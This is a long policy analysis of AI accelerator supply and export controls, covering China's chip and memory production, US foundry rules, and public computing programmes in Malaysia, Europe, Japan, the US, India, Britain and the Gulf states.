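The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks by then, mostly from Samsung. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected China's biggest memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000.

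CXMT may not yet be making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was doing so. Huawei ships chips with HBM of its own design, but has not said who manufactures the memory.

*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960's training version to supply their own high-bandwidth memory. Few could easily do so, because the three companies that make it in volume cannot freely sell it to China. A buyer would need an old stockpile, smuggled memory or a new Chinese supplier. Huawei therefore seems able to design the 960 faster than it can get memory for it.

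Huawei may be able to partly compensate for memory that is slower than Samsung's. In February 2027 its researchers will present a memory stack with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, the current standard. Each connection can then run at half the speed and the stack will still deliver the same amount of data.

Huawei's researchers bond five whole wafers together and then cut them into stacks, so they cannot discard bad chips before stacking them. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the stacks have no bad layer. If 80% work, the share falls to about a third. Spare circuits can make some of the faulty stacks usable. A conference paper is also weak evidence of when a factory can produce the design in volume.

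### Equipment, design software and the Match Act

ASML has never sold an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. It also restricts exports of ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines, the older type that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips. SMIC bought many of them before the restrictions, and ASML can still sell China less advanced models.

The Match Act, a bipartisan US bill, would go much further. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is roughly a quarter of ASML's 2025 revenue. The servicing ban could reduce SMIC's output sooner than the sales ban, because the machines SMIC already has need spare parts, adjustments and software support.

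The Match Act was not law on 9 December 2026. A day earlier, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might postpone it until 2027, but Techkoll reports that the agreed text of the annual defence bill includes it. In July, a Chinese embassy spokesman warned that the chip bills would bring "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, Chow reported.

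China has been preparing for such a ban. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. It also reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even then, the machine may need years of improvement before a factory can run it day and night.

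Design software is a smaller obstacle. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most of the programs that Chinese engineers use to lay out and check chips. In May 2025 the US government barred them from selling these programs to China without a licence, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. Chinese programs cover many of the design steps but are weaker for the most advanced manufacturing processes. Engineers can often keep using software they already have, but they need updates to design for a new process.

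### Why Chinese designers cannot simply go to TSMC

Chinese designers would get more and better chips from TSMC or Samsung than from Chinese foundries, but the United States restricts this by regulating TSMC and Samsung. A 2024 teardown made the need for stricter rules obvious: TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made for Sophgo. The Washington think tank CSIS estimated in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies this way. At 0.4 H100-equivalents each, they could provide 800,000 H100-equivalents, so TSMC may have made a large part of the Chinese-designed computing power that ChinaTalk counted. The growth of Ascend sales up to 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability than it looks.

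BIS introduced the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry often cannot tell what a chip is for, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains. Under the rule, officials therefore presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a restricted data-centre accelerator. The foundry or packaging company needs an export licence unless it can overcome this presumption in one of three ways:

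- The designer is on BIS's approved list or has "authorised" status.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the transistor count.

A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also gives designers more time to get approval. Those that apply by 31 December 2026 can keep their authorised status for 180 days while they wait.

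The rule of 19 November 2026 closed two of these routes to many designers. A foundry can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. That leaves these designers with only approved or authorised status, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026). Companies based in China cannot get authorised status, so their foundries would generally need a licence.

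According to ETNews, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, split an accelerator into pieces with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop this workaround, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the change as giving the government "critical oversight" of such companies.

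The change also affects chips that have nothing to do with AI. Xiaomi's XRing O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has 19 billion transistors. It could qualify under the old count but no longer can under the new rule, according to ETNews. Legitimate start-ups in Singapore face the same problem, and Korean packaging companies fear that they will lose business. If BIS refuses licences for ordinary chips, it will push more Chinese designers towards SMIC, where they will compete with Huawei for capacity.

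### How many chips China will make in 2026

Published estimates differ partly because some are based on Huawei's plans and others on what its suppliers can support. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend products. In December, Bloomberg reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 accelerators, although only about a fifth of its best dies worked. SemiAnalysis assumes that Huawei has used up its stockpiled memory, so its forecast for CXMT gives a lower limit for Huawei's production.

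| Estimate for 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, if new Chinese memory is the limit (SemiAnalysis) | 250,000 910Cs | 200,000 |
| Huawei's plan for the 910C (Bloomberg) | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei's plan for all Ascends (Bloomberg) | 1.6 million dies | up to 640,000 |
| Cambricon's plan (Bloomberg) | 500,000 | about 160,000 at the 590's speed |

Together, Huawei and Cambricon would produce between about 360,000 and 800,000 H100-equivalents in the year. Alibaba, Baidu, Moore Threads and others would add to this, but they need the same factories and memory. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take about five weeks to match the higher figure for Huawei and Cambricon.

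In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He argued that Nvidia improves each chip faster than Huawei can increase its output. McGuire supports strict controls and made the estimate before Huawei brought forward the release of its 2027 chip, so 2% may be too low. But Huawei said in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand.

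Forecasts of market share give a very different impression. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate China's market for AI servers, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of it. But a company can gain share without making many more chips if its main competitor has to leave the market. These shares also omit the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

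### Models trained on Chinese chips

Many Chinese models run on Chinese chips, but far fewer developers have trained one on them. Training needs thousands of chips to exchange data reliably for weeks, whereas a company can answer users' questions with many small, separate groups. These are some of the better-documented cases:

| Model | Developer | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters (2025) | Huawei | 8,192 Ascends |
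| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion (2025) | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascends |
| Qianfan-VL, up to 70 billion (2025) | Baidu | More than 5,000 of Baidu's Kunlun P800s |
| GLM-Image, 16 billion (2026) | Z.ai | Ascends |
| RoboBrain 2.5 (2026) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | About 1,000 Moore Threads S5000s |

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. It reported that its chips ran at more than half of their peak speed for this model and at about 30% for its larger mixture-of-experts model, whose parts have to exchange more data. Chinese chips can therefore complete a substantial training run, though Grok 4 took almost 50 times as much computing as Pangu Ultra.

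Most of these developers either sell the chips or worked closely with the seller, so they had expert help and a reason to report success. In July 2025, anonymous critics accused Huawei of basing another Pangu model on Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Press reports can also confuse training a model with running it. Many said that Z.ai trained its large GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, but Z.ai's launch announcement described running it on chips from Huawei, Moore Threads and other Chinese companies.

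DeepSeek had a much worse experience. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged it to train its next model on Ascends after R1 came out. The chips were unstable, the links between them were slow and the software was poor. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference. These problems date from 2025, and Huawei's 950DT was meant to fix some of them, notably the slow links.

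In September 2026, JD.com's cloud business announced plans for a much bigger test, a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs for training and running models, which it will open to other companies. JD Cloud's president, Cao Peng, cited Moore Threads' "scarce" ability to make training GPUs, according to Yicai's *拥抱国产，京东云拟建设摩尔线程十万卡GPU智算集群* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) reports that Moore Threads has already installed clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs on one network.

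The announcement did not name the chip or give a completion date. If JD Cloud uses S5000s and runs them at 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the cluster could repeat GPT-5's training in under six weeks and do the 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 19 months. Either run would be much larger than any that Chinese developers are known to have done on Chinese chips. But Moore Threads had revenue of only about $210 million in 2025, and even at $5,000 a chip, this order would be worth more than twice that. The company has also been on the US Entity List since 2023, so it cannot use TSMC.

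### Beijing's subsidies and buying restrictions

China's national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. It has invested in SMIC, memory makers and equipment companies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had also cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. Halving the electricity price would offset most of the extra cost of powering the 128,000 Ascends in the earlier example, which use 187 megawatts instead of 80.

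Beijing also restricts foreign chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia chip designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres that were less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Companies have received few H200s even though the Bureau of Industry and Security now considers licences for them. Yicai reports that the industry ministry's latest five-year plan calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips and for more work to adapt software to Chinese chips.

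These policies give Chinese designers customers and experience, but they leave Chinese developers with less computing power. An H200 does as much arithmetic as two 950DTs, and buying one uses none of SMIC's capacity or Huawei's memory. The million H200s that Washington appears to have licensed would provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei and Cambricon plan to produce in 2026. Beijing is accepting weaker models in the next year or two in exchange for independence later.

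### Have the controls sped up Chinese design?

Chinese sales and new products did grow after the controls, as Jensen Huang warned, but many of the projects behind them were older:

| US control | What grew afterwards | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei loses TSMC (September 2020) | Ascend production at SMIC, by about 2023 | The first Ascend 910, launched in 2019 |
| Accelerators and chipmaking tools (October 2022) | 7-nanometre chips in Huawei phones, from August 2023 | SMIC 7-nanometre chips for bitcoin miners, shipped from 2021 |
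| High-bandwidth memory (December 2024) | Chinese development, but no volume production by November 2026 | CXMT's memory factories |
| Nvidia's H20 (April 2025) | Cambricon's revenue, up about tenfold in 2025 | Cambricon's data-centre chips, sold since 2018 |

Cambricon is the best case for Huang's argument. Its revenue stayed at about 0.7 billion yuan a year from 2021 to 2023, reached 1.2 billion in 2024 and exceeded 11 billion in 2025. Chinese companies that could no longer count on Nvidia clearly needed another supplier. But the rise began in the last quarter of 2024, before the H20 ban. The controls had also hurt Cambricon earlier, when the US government put it on the Entity List in December 2022 and cut off its access to TSMC.

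Equipment sales are weaker evidence that the October 2022 controls caused a sudden switch to Chinese tools. Sales at Naura, the largest Chinese equipment maker, grew by 60% in 2021, 52% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Growth slowed after the controls, when a sudden switch should have sped it up. It might have slowed even more without them, since a company rarely keeps growing by 60% a year, but the boom had clearly started before the controls.

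Studies of individual firms examine technology restrictions in general rather than those on AI chips specifically. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) uses patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value for Chinese firms, which is consistent with companies reinventing things they could previously buy. However, patents are a poor guide to how many usable chips a company can produce, and the correlation cannot fully separate the effect of American restrictions from that of Chinese subsidies.

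*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers affected by export controls lost Chinese customers and did not replace them elsewhere. Their shares lost a combined $130 billion in value, and their profits and employment fell. This supports Huang's warning that controls hurt American companies, although Nvidia has since grown enormously with hardly any Chinese sales.

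The effect of export controls probably depends on what Washington restricts. A ban on finished accelerators sends buyers to Chinese designers at once, and those sales fund the designers' next chip. A ban on memory or lithography machines also encourages Chinese suppliers, but it limits how many accelerators Chinese designers can deliver in the meantime. Two years after the memory ban, Huawei has a novel design for a replacement, but its customers have to find their own memory.

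## Can public money give other countries the means to train?

China subsidises almost every stage of its AI chip supply, from equipment makers to data centres' electricity bills. Most other governments fund only one or two of chip designs, factories, and computing time for their own researchers and companies. Only computing time lets anyone train a model soon, and nearly all of it runs on American chips. Funding for designs and factories takes years to produce results, and no government outside the United States and China has yet used it to produce an accelerator that frontier developers use.

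### Malaysia's agreement with Arm

In March 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years. *Malaysia is buying Arm’s blueprints for $250 million* (Lim, 2025) reports that local companies will get access to seven high-end designs, and that the government hopes for ten chip companies, each with annual revenue of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Arm will also train 10,000 people. According to Azhar of Reuters, Malaysia wants to produce its own GPUs within five to ten years.

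The government grants access through "tokens", each for either Flexible Access or a compute subsystem. It offered the first four tokens to three companies in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Economy's *Government Strengthens National IC Design Capability Through Malaysia–Arm Strategic Partnership* (2026). The Star's *Four Malaysian companies receive six Arm technology access approvals, says Akmal Nasrullah* (2026) reports a total of six by July, three of them for subsystems. Southeast Asia Connect later counted eight.

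A token is an offer that a company still has to take up. The chip designer SkyeChip signed up for Flexible Access in June but was still studying the terms for a subsystem, according to BusinessToday's *SkyeChip Signs Definitive Agreement For ARM Flexible Token Programme* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia targets Arm collaboration chips to enter production by 2030* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government wants the Arm-based chips in production by 2030.

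The ministry has promised to judge the programme by products, patents and skilled jobs. In October 2026 it presented six locally designed products, including a drone controller and an AI processor for cameras and robots. AsiaOne's *Malaysia unveils homegrown chips worth RM300m* (2026) puts their combined sales potential at about $70 million, less than 1% of what the ten hoped-for companies are supposed to earn in a year. The economy minister said the products still had to win customers.

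None of this helps anyone train a large model, because a Neoverse subsystem is the basis for a host processor, and the GPU that Malaysia wants would need a different design. The revenue target also looks very ambitious for host processors. At $3,000 each, a company would have to sell 500,000 a year to earn $1.5 billion. With one host for every two accelerators, that would be enough for a million accelerators. The obvious customers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all design their own host processors.

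Training engineers may be the best part of the deal. Malaysia's two chip-design parks have only 407 engineers between them, so even a small share of the 10,000 trainees would be a substantial addition. The same $250 million would buy about 4,700 of Nvidia's GB300s in complete racks, at the price Apple reportedly paid. Those chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in just over a week, but they would be out of date long before the deal's ten years were up.

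### European and Japanese processors

In November 2026 SkyeChip signed a preliminary agreement, not yet binding, with the French company SiPearl to develop a server processor from an Arm subsystem. Their joint venture would apply to the Malaysian authorities for the Arm licence and need export-control clearances, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip and SiPearl explore collaboration*.

SiPearl's first processor, Rhea1, shows how far a chip project can fall behind schedule. The European Union wanted a server processor that would make it less dependent on American companies. Heise online's *Europe's "most complex server processor" is running* (2026) reports that the chip should have been available in 2021, but SiPearl first switched one on in May 2026 and planned to start deliveries at the end of the year. In September it gave samples to Bull, which is building the chip into the German supercomputer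 JUPITER, according to ServerNews' *SiPearl поставила первые образцы европейского серверного процессора Rhea1 для суперкомпьютера JUPITER* (2026).

Rhea1 was not expensive by the standards of chip design. SiPearl's first large funding round raised €130 million, including €32 million from a Taiwanese investor (eeNews Europe (2025)). The EU has put in more than €40 million, partly as grants, according to Byrne in *SiPearl Targets European Supercomputer*. The delay has been a bigger problem than the expense, because the chip's 80 Neoverse V1 cores date from 2021 and Amazon already has the V3 in Graviton5.

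JUPITER also shows how little a home-grown host processor matters for training. Its 2,600 Rhea1 chips will provide about 5 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 0.5% of the machine's total. If they were four times as fast with 16-bit numbers, they would match about 20 H100s. The rest of JUPITER, which uses 24,000 Nvidia GH200s with their own Grace host processors, was working long before the Rhea1 chips arrived (ITdaily).

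Rhea1 is a European design with British cores, Korean memory and a Taiwanese manufacturer. According to All About Industries' *The First European HPC Processor Is Being Manufactured By TSMC*, no foundry in Europe could make such a complex chip economically, and Rhea2 will probably have to be made in Asia too because it is planned for a 3-nanometre process.

Japan has a stronger starting point. Fujitsu designs its own Arm-compatible cores and built Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, around them. The government is partly funding Fujitsu's next server processor, the 144-core Monaka, which the company plans to ship in 2027. But TSMC will make Monaka too. Fujitsu and the research institute Riken announced in August 2025 that Nvidia would design the GPUs for Fugaku's successor. Japan can therefore supply a good host processor for a training cluster, but it still relies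 on an American company for the GPUs that do the training.

### American factories, the Intel stake and tariffs

US companies design the best accelerators but have most of them made in Taiwan. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, plus a tax credit. By the end of 2024, the Commerce Department had awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC, $6.2 billion to Micron and $4.7 billion to Samsung.

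TSMC's factory in Arizona has done the most for AI so far. It began mass-producing 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. A wafer holds about 60 dies of Blackwell's size, and each GPU needs two. If 70% of the dies work, 100,000 GPUs take about 4,800 wafers. TSMC originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month in Arizona. At that rate, it could make the dies for 100,000 GPUs, enough for a very large cluster, in about a week.

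Accelerators also need packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and in 2025 the Arizona wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The packaging company Amkor planned to start production in Arizona in 2028, and SK Hynix planned to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from the same year. Until then, a war or blockade around Taiwan could stop the supply of accelerators even if the Arizona factory kept running.

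Intel is the main American alternative to TSMC, but its foundry has lost billions of dollars a year. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned $8.9 billion of grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received into a stake of just under 10%. The government can also buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which discourages Intel from selling the factories. But the deal also released Intel from most of the conditions of its original grant, which had tied payments to construction progress, so the government gave up some control over what its money built.

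Tariffs are meant to bring in factories without spending public money. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips in August 2025, with an exemption for companies that build in America. The 25% tariff of January 2026 is much narrower and exempts chips that go into American data centres. Without that exemption, a developer importing 100,000 GB300s would have paid about $1 billion extra. A day after the January tariff, Taiwan promised that its companies would invest $250 billion in the US, and firms that build chip factories there can import a certain number of chips tariff-free. The threat of a tariff may therefore have done more to attract factories than the tariff itself.

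American factories give a developer in another country some security but don't make it independent, because US export rules apply to Nvidia's chips wherever TSMC makes them.

### Rapidus

Japan is trying to go from almost nothing to the most advanced chip manufacturing in one step. By late 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion) to the chipmaker Rapidus and planned to raise the total to about ¥2.9 trillion by March 2028. Rapidus made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. Running a profitable factory is much harder than making test transistors, though, and Samsung, with decades of experience, has struggled to get good yields from its newest processes.

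Rapidus also has to find customers who will take a risk on an untested foundry. Malaysian chip designers joined its partner network in October 2026 (Tan, 2026, *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*). They may bring useful small orders, but a factory like this usually needs a few very large ones.

If Rapidus succeeds, a Japanese accelerator designer would no longer need TSMC to make its processors. It would still need high-bandwidth memory, software that developers want to use, and a design good enough to compete with Nvidia's. Rapidus uses IBM's process technology and ASML's machines, so the US and Dutch governments could both hinder its work.

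### Europe's AI gigafactories

Buying computing time avoids most of these difficulties. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Under the plan, the EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion (EUbusiness, *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, 2026). Bids were due by 12 November. The winners should hear by early 2027 and will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating.

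Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for the gigafactories to start operating. A builder that took the full 18 months would have to sign around January 2027 to meet that target, so even a short delay in choosing the winners could push the opening into the second half of 2028.

The budget looks too small for the plan. At the exchange rate used for the public share in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), €30 billion is about $34 billion, or $4.9 billion for each of seven sites. Each site is supposed to have at least 100,000 advanced chips. At the price Apple reportedly paid, 100,000 GB300s in racks would cost $5.1 billion to $5.5 billion, before any spending on buildings or power. The EU will need more private money, fewer sites or cheaper chips. Only about €1 billion had been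 committed when the bidding opened, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026).

If a site does get 100,000 GB300s, each performing 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at peak, and uses them at 40% of that speed, it could do

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days

That is more than the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. The table gives the same calculation for other public or state-backed systems, and the time each would need for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about what the trend implies for the largest run of late 2026. All the figures are based on one job getting all of a system's chips.

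| Programme | Accelerators | FLOP in 100 days | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: allocation for Sarvam AI | 4,096 H100s | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 98 years |
| Britain: Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 73 years |
| EU and Germany: JUPITER | 24,000 GH200s | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 17 years |
| Gulf: G42 or Humain, under 2025 approvals | 35,000 GB300s | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 years |
| EU: one gigafactory | 100,000 GB300s | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 19 months |
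| EU: one gigafactory with newer chips, 8-bit | 100,000 Rubins | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 12 weeks |

A gigafactory full of Rubin GPUs could therefore comfortably do a 2026 frontier run, but it would open in 2028. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will take about 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the middle of that year, nine times what the site could do in 100 days. Newer chips would narrow the gap if the EU can get them as early as American companies do.

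JUPITER, a supercomputer that Europe already has, could repeat GPT-5's estimated training run in about 80 days. Doing so would displace the climate scientists, physicists and other researchers who share the machine.

### Computing time in India and Britain

India spreads its money more widely. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, pays part of the price when Indian developers rent accelerators from private data centres. By late 2025 it offered about 38,000 chips for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each. The chips belong to many providers, so nobody can use all of them for one large training run.

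The Indian government gave Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to train models for Indian languages. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. Those chips could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in under a month.

Britain built its own machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. Researchers apply for time on it and don't pay cloud prices. It is very useful for safety research and scientific models, but it has fewer than 6,000 accelerators. The government plans to expand its public AI computing 20-fold by 2030. Over the same five years, the computing used in frontier training runs would grow about 3,000-fold on the current trend.

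### The Gulf states buy American chips

The Gulf states have money and electricity, so their main obstacle has been getting US permission to import advanced chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the US announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth were to go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

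Under that arrangement, most of the computing in Abu Dhabi would serve developers such as OpenAI, the main customer for the campus's first gigawatt. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home. G42 had made an earlier concession, agreeing to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

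The first large approvals came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. With that many chips, either company could repeat Grok 4's training run in under six months. No European or Indian programme had anything comparable in operation at the time, but the US government can refuse to let either company buy more.

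### The case for spending short of the frontier

Public computing is enough to train many useful models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, and its developers published the training data and methods, which commercial laboratories almost never do. A hospital or ministry that wants to know exactly how a model was made has few other choices.

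Apertus used more computing than DeepSeek-V3 but is much weaker on general tests. Its developers used only data that was openly usable, which explains some of the difference, but DeepSeek also had more experience in getting good results from few chips. This is an argument for public computing as a way to learn, because engineers can only find out how to run 4,000 accelerators together if they have access to that many.

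A government that buys several hundred thousand accelerators may also get a discount by threatening to switch suppliers, as OpenAI seems to have done.

Bargaining with Washington is harder. A country probably gains more influence from one product that others can't replace than from modest shares of many markets. The Netherlands has influence because nobody else can make ASML's machines. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging, testing and assembly, but in November 2026 the US still put it among the five countries that need licences for advanced chips.

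Security of supply is the best reason to subsidise chip factories. A factory in Arizona or Hokkaido insures against disruption in Taiwan, even if it looks wasteful while Taiwan's factories are running normally. Carmakers, hospitals and armed forces benefit as well as AI developers, so it would be a mistake to judge the whole subsidy by how many FLOP it adds.

### The case against

The sums are small compared with what private companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's public contribution to the gigafactories is slightly more than that, spread over several years and seven sites. If the aim is a European frontier model, putting most of the money into one site would give a better chance than dividing it among seven, but member states would have to agree on who gets it.

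Accelerators also lose value faster than roads or power stations. On the trend above, the Rubin gigafactory could do about 1/9 of a frontier run when it opened in mid-2028, 1/46 a year later and about 1/230 by mid-2030. It could still train small models and run models for users, but a government that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to keep buying new chips. It would also be left with the old ones, which private renters can swap for newer chips when their contracts end.

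Subsidies can also produce companies that depend on them. SiPearl kept its public support despite delays because the EU had no other European server processor to back. Malaysia has spread its Arm access among at least four companies, which limits the damage if one fails but leaves none of them with enough money to develop a competitive server chip.

A government that mainly fears American export rules gains little protection from a building full of Nvidia chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited Poland to 790 million TPP. A gigafactory with 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s would have 3.6 billion, more than four times the national limit. The US later dropped the rule, but Poland had no say in either decision.
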